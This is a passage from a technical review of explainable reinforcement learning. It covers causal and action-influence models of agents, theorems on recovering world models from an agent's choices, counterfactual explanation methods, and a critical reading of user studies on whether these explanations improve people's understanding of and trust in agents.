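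They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to be either. After seeing it take the red pill, their model gives a probability of 0.996 that it prefers red, and 0.992 that it would have taken red in the other room. The 0.992 is roughly 0.996² + 0.004², where the first term covers the case where the agent prefers red and takes it both times, and the second covers the case where it prefers green but takes red by mistake both times.

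The answer depends entirely on which reference agents are chosen. An agent that takes the red pill in one room and the green pill in the other would fit the recording equally well, but it has no weight in the model. Déletang and colleagues accept that such claims are not meaningful without a suitable group of known agents.

### Action-influence models

These graphs describe what influences the agent, whereas *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) models what the agent's actions influence, to answer "why" and "why not" questions. Its action-influence model is a causal graph in which every arrow is associated with an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this model as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

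Madumal and colleagues draw the graph by hand. Their graph for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II has nine variables and four actions. One chain runs from the number of supply depots to the number of the agent's own units, then to the enemy units and buildings destroyed. They fit the equations by regression on the agent's experience during training. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took, so only steps in which the agent built a depot update the equation for how building one changes the number of depots.

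To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from it to the reward and reports the first and last links. To answer "why not", it builds the same kind of chain for the rejected action and reports where the two differ. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, two barracks and 22 units. According to the model, the best conditions for building barracks would differ only in having three depots, so a template produces the answer that the agent wants more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

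This answer may be true of the game without being true of the agent. The equations describe what depots do, and the method assumes that the agent builds them for that reason. If the agent built depots out of habit, the user would get much the same answer. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9 per cent in BipedalWalker, a walking task whose continuous actions the method doesn't handle well. Good predictions show that the account fits the agent's behaviour, but nobody changed the number of depots to see whether the agent would switch to barracks.

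### The study with participants

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people predict the StarCraft agent's actions. They recruited 120 participants online and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips and, in the groups with explanations, could ask why the agent did or did not take an action. They then saw eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned none.

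| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action-influence model | 10.90 |
| Action-influence model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The main version scored 2.4 points higher than no explanation (p = 0.006) and 2.0 points higher than the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either. The improvement is moderate, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8.

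Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than the relevant-variable ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly between the two. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

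### Would the system adapt?

An answer such as "because its goal is to destroy more units" assumes that the system has a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a causal test of that assumption, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

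In their example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

```
in one episode    choice → position → cheese obtained

across episodes   how slippery the ice is ──→ the mouse's decision rule
                  where the cheese tends to be ──→ the mouse's decision rule
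```

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, this probability falls to 0.3, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side opposite its choice. The two lower arrows in the graph represent these responses.

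Further interventions can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If an experimenter hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The mouse can adapt only if the change lasts for many episodes and it can learn from them. Déletang and colleagues changed single episodes after training had ended, so they learned what a fixed policy responds to but not whether further training would adapt it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, while the policy together with its training process is. A world model complicates this because if a researcher corrects the transition model to reflect new ice, PlaNet can choose differently at the next step, whereas DreamerV3's actor will not change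 until it is retrained.

### What an agent must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to many changes must have learned something about how its environment works. They consider an agent that makes one decision, and they change the environment by intervening on its variables, sometimes choosing between interventions at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. If it chooses optimally under every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its reward. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned.

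The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent cannot see whether there is a box in the right branch of a corridor. Going right earns 1 if the branch is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while going left always earns 0.5. The experimenter announces that, with probability m, someone will put a box there regardless, and raises m until the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at m = 0.375, the two options must be equally good at that point:

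```
0.375 + (1 − 0.375) p = 0.5,    so p = 0.2
```

The agent therefore acts as if a box is normally present 20 per cent of the time. The experimenter can repeat this with a lever set to "up" and then to "down". If p differs between the two settings, the lever affects the box. Repeating this for every variable reveals the whole graph, including variables that the agent never observes.

Real agents are not optimal. If an agent's expected reward falls short of the maximum by a small amount δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal choices.

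The theorem requires robustness to interventions on all the relevant variables, which is far more than anyone has shown for Dreamer or PlaNet. It also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change the part of the environment that determines its reward, as they do in most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to such tasks.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

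*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and three colleagues, covers agents that act over many steps. It replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and for every such goal it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

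```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the mouse's ice, P is 0.75. An agent that is optimal for sequences of up to 51 subgoals lets us estimate this probability to within 0.09. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, the error can reach 0.12, so even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long sequences. The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition that occurs 1 per cent of the time, the error can reach 0.02 even with the optimal agent, which is twice the probability being estimated.

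The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose the mouse will try to step right 50 times, and it can meet its goal if either at most k or more than k of those tries work. Its first action commits it to one or the other. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 37 or 38, the probability that each try works must be about 0.75.

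The researchers also ran a version of this procedure on trained agents. The recovered models' average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals, and the models were accurate even for agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. The paper proves that nobody can recover a useful model from their choices, even if the agents are optimal. Such an agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work, so it would choose the same action whether the probabilities of success were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that cannot observe the whole state.

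### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

The title of the 2025 paper suggests that a researcher could look inside the agent and find a world model. The theorem supports the weaker claim that a good enough policy is, in the paper's words, "informationally equivalent" to an accurate world model. An agent could be a huge table that lists an action for every history and every goal. If the actions are good enough, the theorem applies, and a researcher can work out from the table that the ice has a probability of 0.75. But the table has no entry for the ice, and looking up an action involves no prediction, so there is no latent state to edit.

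No realistic agent could store such a table, and learning one model and using it for every goal may well be easier for a network with limited capacity. This argument about training is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem, which holds for any architecture.

The paper points out that interpretability researchers also infer a world model from the existence of a method for recovering it, such as a probe. The comparison is fair, but both methods leave it uncertain whether the agent uses a model when it acts. Recovering information from an agent's choices has one advantage over probing. The information must have shaped those choices, at least during training, whereas a probe may find information that has no effect on behaviour.

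An agent's predictive information may be outside the component labelled "world model", as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The poor predictions they measured do not contradict the theorem, because they trained each agent for a single task, not for a wide range of goals. But these results are a reason not to use the theorem to decide where to edit.

### Interventions as training data

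Designers can also use changes in a simulator to teach a world model what its actions cause. As described earlier, *Do-JEPA* trains a world model on the difference between two latent futures that start from one saved simulator state. The saved state includes the random numbers and the details of which objects are touching, so that replaying a branch reproduces it exactly. With a for the chosen action and 0 for a reference action, usually doing nothing, the training target is:

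```
Δz = z(after a) − z(after 0)
```

Comparing the two branches should cancel out whatever they share, including background patterns. The control model was trained on the same branches as separate examples, without the comparison. With the comparison, a model that learns from images made 28.4 per cent smaller errors than the control in predicting the latent effect of an action, and 13.5 per cent smaller errors in predicting the physical effect. Training with the comparison from the start made ordinary predictions worse, but adding it to an already trained model did not.

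In a simulated system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, the irrelevant variables changed along with the action during training, with a correlation of 0.95. A model designed so that each action directly affects one variable selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. After training with labels from the paired branches, it selected the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases. The model with the lowest prediction error had no record of which object an action affects first, so prediction error alone would not have exposed the problem.

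The method needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly, and these results concern predictions, not the reasons for an agent's choices. But the same pairs could help with latent edits. If the two branches have the same action and differ only in whether there is a box, Δz shows everything the box changes in the latent state.

### Changing both on the same case

Changing the environment can alter an agent's choice without showing which mechanism produced it. Agent A goes left on grass, and two mechanisms could explain this. The network may represent the floor as grass, and the output layers may respond to that. Or it may have learned to infer the pill's location from the floor, so that it represents a pill on the left and goes to it. Changing the floor sends the agent right in both cases, because the new image alters everything the network computes from the floor. A latent edit can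 distinguish the two mechanisms by changing the represented location of the pill without changing the representation of the floor.

The latent edit may create a state that the agent could never reach, whereas a changed maze is always a situation that the simulator allows. The changed maze may still be unfamiliar to the agent, as it was for Agent A, which had never seen a pill on the "wrong" floor before the experiment.

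Running both interventions on the same case helps to catch the errors of each. Suppose agent A is in a grass maze and goes left. The researcher changes the floor to sand in one run, and in another swaps only the record of the floor in the latent state:

| Real floor changed | Record of the floor swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes right | Goes right | The record of the floor carries the effect |
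| Goes right | Goes left | The effect passes through something else, such as a represented pill, or the swap missed part of the record |
| Goes left | Goes right | The swap changed more than the floor, or worked through an abnormal pathway |
| Goes left | Goes left | The floor does not drive this choice |

In the second case, the researcher can copy the whole latent state from the sand run, which should send the agent right, and then copy smaller and smaller parts until the effect disappears. In the third, the researcher can compare the edited latent state with the one the model forms on its own in the sand run, which may show what else the swap changed.

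A combined test can measure how much of the effect passes through the record. The researcher changes the real floor to sand but keeps restoring the old record of grass, since each new image would otherwise overwrite it. Suppose the new floor lowers the probability of going left from 0.98 to 0.02, and restoring the record raises it to 0.82. The record then accounts for 0.80 of the 0.96 change, or about 83 per cent. The rest may come from the represented pill, or from a part of the record the researcher failed to restore.

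## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand an agent?

Researchers run interventions like these to learn why an agent acts as it does. The people who use the agent need an explanation they can follow without reading its code, and many researchers have tried giving them counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation shows a state similar to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. For the agent in the corridor, it could show the camera image of the box beside an image of the same corridor without the box, with a note that the agent would have turned right in the second case.

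### How to generate the other state

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, edited the agent's own internal code. Their agents play Atari games and have no world model. A network A turns the screen s into a code z of 256 numbers, and a last layer π computes the action probabilities from z. The method uses gradient descent to find a nearby code at which the agent is more likely to take a chosen action, then draws a picture to go with it:

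```
z        = A(s)
z*       = a code close to z at which the agent prefers action a'
picture  = G( E(s), π(z*) )
```

E is a separate encoder trained to keep everything about the screen except what predicts the agent's action, and the generator G fills in the missing part. The edited code therefore affects the generated screen only through the action probabilities. G produces a screen that would usually go with those probabilities, but its training doesn't check that the agent would take the chosen action on that screen.

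In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) use image translation, the technique that turns pictures of horses into zebras. They sort game screens by the action the agent chose on each, then train a generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another while changing as little as possible. When they fed the generated screens back to five agents, the agents took the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for screens made with Olson and colleagues' method. Choosing at random among the agents' five or six actions would give 17 to 20 per cent. Both methods might do better in a fairer test, because the agents read four successive frames and the researchers gave them four copies of one generated frame, in which nothing moves.

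*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for states that the agent can reach from its current state. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and keeps only the states in which the agent actually chooses the desired action, so every explanation is correct about the action. It ranks these states higher if they are few steps away, if the agent is likely to visit them, and if they still lead to the desired action when chance events turn out differently. In a small grid game, the method found an explanation for 75 per cent of requests, and most of the failures concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. It also could not produce the corridor without a box unless the agent, or chance, could remove the box.

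*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), a later method, changes the agent's past actions instead of its state. After a car crash, an evolutionary algorithm varies the agent's last five actions and keeps the sequences that would have avoided the crash. It favours small, recent changes that would also work if the other drivers behaved differently. The algorithm found at least one such sequence for 89 per cent of 247 crashes. These sequences show how the agent could have avoided the crash, but not why it didn't.

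### A world model that runs backwards

Of these methods, only that of Singh and colleagues (May 2025) uses a world model. A user says what the agent should have done, and DreamerV3's ordinary world model can predict the state that would have followed. A reverse world model then generates a state that could have come before it. The researchers trained this second model alongside the first, on the same recorded sequences in reverse order and without the rewards. It predicts a latent code for the earlier state, and a decoder turns the code into an image. The image is meant to show the user what the agent would have had to expect the world to look like to choose the desired action.

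Singh and colleagues tested the images with 70 people recruited online, 37 of whom received them and 33 of whom did not. The participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that common sense would help little. Each participant saw four failures, one for each change the researchers had made to the kitchen or its surroundings.

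For each failure, both groups saw a video and four snapshots, including one of the moment when the agent first went wrong. The explanation group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change that caused the failure | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
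|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long per failure as the control group (3.55 minutes versus 3.68).

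### Did participants learn about the agent or about the kitchen?

The improvement is large and does not depend on pooling the answers. The overall comparison treats 280 answers as independent, although each person gave four, so its p-value is too small. But the four separate comparisons each use one answer per person, and all four remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

What the participants had learned is less clear. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed layout so that it would overfit and fail when something changed. An image of what such an agent expects therefore mostly shows its training layout. Participants were asked what had changed, so they could answer by comparing two pictures, without understanding how the agent chooses its actions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this problem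 when participants are asked which change would alter an agent's action, because a counterfactual explanation commonly contains the answer.

The control group received nothing in place of the generated images. A third group could have been given an ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen, to test whether the reverse world model's images helped more than that. If this group had also reached 65 per cent, the benefit would have come from seeing the old layout.

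The failure that was hardest to diagnose is the most informative about the agent. To find the cause, people had to realise that the agent depended on a missing object that the recipe didn't need, which they would not expect. Only 27 per cent did so with the explanation, but just 3 per cent did without it.

Singh and colleagues do not report testing whether the agent takes the desired action when placed in the generated states. The reverse model learns which states tended to come before others in the agent's experience. This is a reasonable way to guess where the agent would take an action, but that experience includes actions from early in training, and the actor is not used to train the reverse model. In a simulator, the researchers could easily check an image by rebuilding the pictured kitchen, running the agent in it and discarding the image if the agent still did not take the desired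 action. They also suggest that users could control an agent by rearranging its surroundings to match such an image, but they did not test this.

### What earlier participants could do

The four earlier studies set different tasks and compared the explanations with different things, so we cannot rank the methods by their scores.

| Study | Task | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
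| Olson and colleagues | Tell which of two Space Invaders agents is flawed | 60 | The same people before the explanations | 57% rose to 90% with generated images; 63% fell to 47% with real frames |
| Huber and colleagues | Name the object that matters most to each of three Pac-Man agents | 81 | No explanation | 1.65 correct out of 3, against 0.80 |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, RACCER | Predict an agent's actions in a grid game | 121 | Explanations from GANterfactual-RL | 76.2% correct, against 70.9% |
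| Gajcin and Dusparic, ACTER | Find the action that led to a crash, and correct it | 60 | Naming that action without an alternative | Found: 42.6% against 42.2%; corrected: 17.0% against 18.5% |

In the Space Invaders study, the flawed agent could not see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants played the game, watched a video of each agent and guessed which was flawed. They then saw ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. Nobody identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60 per cent of the 30 people who saw generated images identified it after the explanations.

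The other 30 participants saw real game frames, the closest to the original among 25 million in which the agent had taken a different action. Only 17 per cent of these participants identified the flaw. The frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants said they were confusing.

The paper gives conflicting p-values for the improvement with generated images, 0.0011 in one section and 10⁻⁹ in another, but the counts are enough to estimate the p-value. Of 30 people, 17 were right before and 27 after. A standard paired test gives a p-value between about 0.002 and 0.02, regardless of how the individual answers changed.

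This success is odd, because the generated pictures probably didn't lead the agents to take the intended actions. When Huber and colleagues applied the same method to the same two agents, its pictures produced the intended action only 17 and 18 per cent of the time. They suggest that people could find the flaw without correct pictures by noticing which object never changed, which in the flawed agent's pictures was the ship. Olson and colleagues had also used a stronger setting for that agent to make the changes easier to see, so the two sets of pictures may have differed for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

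Huber and colleagues set a harder task, asking people to recognise the strategies of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One mostly chased blue ghosts, another went for power pills and the third avoided ghosts. Huber and colleagues' pictures helped people more than Olson and colleagues' did (1.65 correct against 1.18). However, they excluded 7 of the 30 people in the group with the best result and none in the control group. People could be excluded for not looking at the explanations, but the control group had none to look at, so those left in the explanation group may have been more attentive.

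The RACCER study supports the claim that reachable states help people predict an agent better than translated images do, by about 5 percentage points. It had no group without explanations, so it does not show that either kind is better than no explanation. In the grid game, translated images were correct about the agent's action only 58 per cent of the time and sometimes showed impossible boards, which made them a weak baseline.

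Understanding an agent's strategy did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which Pac-Man agent they would pick to score points or to survive, and found no significant difference between the groups. In the RACCER study, people picked the right one of two agents 53 per cent of the time with RACCER and 59 per cent with translated images, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. Knowing that an agent chases blue ghosts, for example, helps little if you don't know how many points the ghosts are worth.

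### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer research includes few direct tests of counterfactual explanations for agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied these methods only in simplified environments such as Gridworld and Atari games. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Amitai and colleagues (2024), who showed people videos of what would have happened on a simulated highway if the agent had acted differently. These videos, like those decoded from Dreamer's imagined rollouts, show the consequences of a choice but not necessarily the reason for it.

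A study of other kinds of explanation gives reason to distrust participants' own ratings. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used one of four explanation methods to identify an agent's goal. They were right 53.0 per cent of the time with the best method and between 22.5 and 34.9 per cent with the others, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and most of their ratings of the explanations were unrelated to accuracy.

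Several newer studies still rely on such ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed people small causal models of what agents were doing and reports average scores of 4.63 for understanding and 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as explained. Every average it gives is a rounded multiple of one eighth, as would be expected from a sample of eight people. *ReShap* (2026) separates the two questions, asking people to work out an agent's action in one task and to rate their trust in a separate task. But participants can see a simplified version of the agent's policy during the first task, so their answers measure whether they can read that version, not whether it matches the agent.

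The best recent evidence that counterfactual explanations help comes from a study of AI-assisted decisions that did not involve an agent. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to four conditions, including no explanation, "point" counterfactuals and "interval" counterfactuals. Only the interval explanations significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust. In the corridor example, an interval explanation might show how far to the side the box would have to be before the agent turned right, instead of a single picture with the box removed.

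### When the picture is right and the explanation is wrong

A participant can draw the wrong conclusion from a generated picture even when it looks real and the agent takes the predicted action in it. In the T-shaped maze, Agent A chose its arm by the type of floor and ignored the pill. Suppose a researcher trains an image translator on the agent's ordinary runs, where the floor type always matches the pill's side. To turn a "left" image into a "right" image that looks familiar, the translator will probably both change the floor and move the pill.

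The agent would indeed go right in the new maze. But a participant who sees the pill move will probably conclude that the agent follows the pill. This participant would predict the agent's actions perfectly in every ordinary maze, and so would pass a prediction test on similar cases, like the one in the RACCER study, despite the misunderstanding. A picture in which only the floor changes would be a better explanation, even though it shows a maze the agent never saw in training.

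An agent's memory adds a further difficulty. Dreamer's actor also reads h_t, so the same picture can lead to different actions after different histories. At the fork, the box is out of view, so removing it would not change the picture. An explanation would have to show what the agent saw earlier or describe what its latent state records.

Videos can mislead viewers when chance events differ between them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two believable rollouts under different actions are not a proper counterfactual comparison if hidden background factors also differ. If someone steps into the corridor only in the video of the right turn, viewers may blame the turn for the collision. Reusing the same random draws in both rollouts removes this difference, provided the draws have the same meaning after either action.

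### Why trust can rise without understanding

A detailed explanation can make people feel they understand an agent, whether or not they do. In the ACTER study, people who saw complete alternative sequences were no better at finding or correcting the mistake, but they reported more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.034) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call the false confidence worrying. The evidence for it is modest because they tested eight ratings, and none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

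In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations from a language model raised people's perceived understanding of an AI system and their perceived trust in it. Trust appeared to rise partly because people felt they understood the system better. Both measures were self-reports, so people who liked the explanations may have rated both higher.

Understanding can also improve when satisfaction does not. The Pac-Man players who saw Huber and colleagues' pictures understood the agents better than the control group did, but were no more satisfied. People who saw Olson and colleagues' pictures were less satisfied than those who saw none, and some participants complained about visual flaws. In Madumal and colleagues' study, causal explanations improved predictions without significantly raising trust.

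More trust isn't always better, either. In the coffee study, every video showed an agent failing, so it is unclear whether a well-informed person should have trusted the agent more. The trust questions also referred to "the tool", which some participants may have taken to mean the explanations.

An explanation should help people rely on an agent when it is reliable and not when it isn't. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar rooms are equally common, and an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in familiar rooms and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while a person working alone succeeds 60 per cent of the time in both. If people hand over half of the tasks in each kind of room, the overall success rate is 60 per cent. An explanation that makes them hand over 70 per cent in each raises trust, but success stays at 60 per cent because the gain in familiar rooms cancels the loss in unfamiliar ones.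 If they handed over 70 per cent in familiar rooms and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones, success would rise to 66 per cent.

### Showing people a validated latent edit

No study seems to have shown participants the results of a validated latent intervention. Olson and colleagues came closest by editing the agent's own latent code, but participants saw a picture that G generated from the resulting action probabilities. Singh and colleagues generated and decoded latent codes without testing how the actor responded to them. The experiments with the most careful checks on edits, such as Liu and Chen's comparisons with native counterfactuals, included no human participants and no agent making choices.

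A study could combine the two kinds of work. In the corridor example, the researchers would first erase the agent's record of the box. They would then check that the agent turns right about as often as in ordinary runs without a box, and that random edits of the same size don't have this effect. They would tell participants the result in plain terms, for example "without its record of the box, the agent turned right in 70 runs out of 100". They would also need to say that they had changed the agent's memory and not the corridor, or participants might think the agent could see the difference.

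Other groups would receive no explanation, an equally polished picture without the validated result, or an ordinary image of a corridor without a box. If all the groups with pictures did equally well, the validation would not have affected what people learned, although it would still matter for judging whether the explanation was true.

To measure understanding, the researchers would ask participants to predict the agent's turn in new corridors where the rival explanations imply different turns, such as one with a box in the left branch and another with a dark stain there instead. To measure trust, they would let participants choose in each corridor between handing control to the agent and steering themselves, with a payment for reaching the reward. They should include some corridors where the agent usually fails. The analysis would have to account for each person giving several answers,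 and the researchers should fix the rules for excluding people before they see any results.
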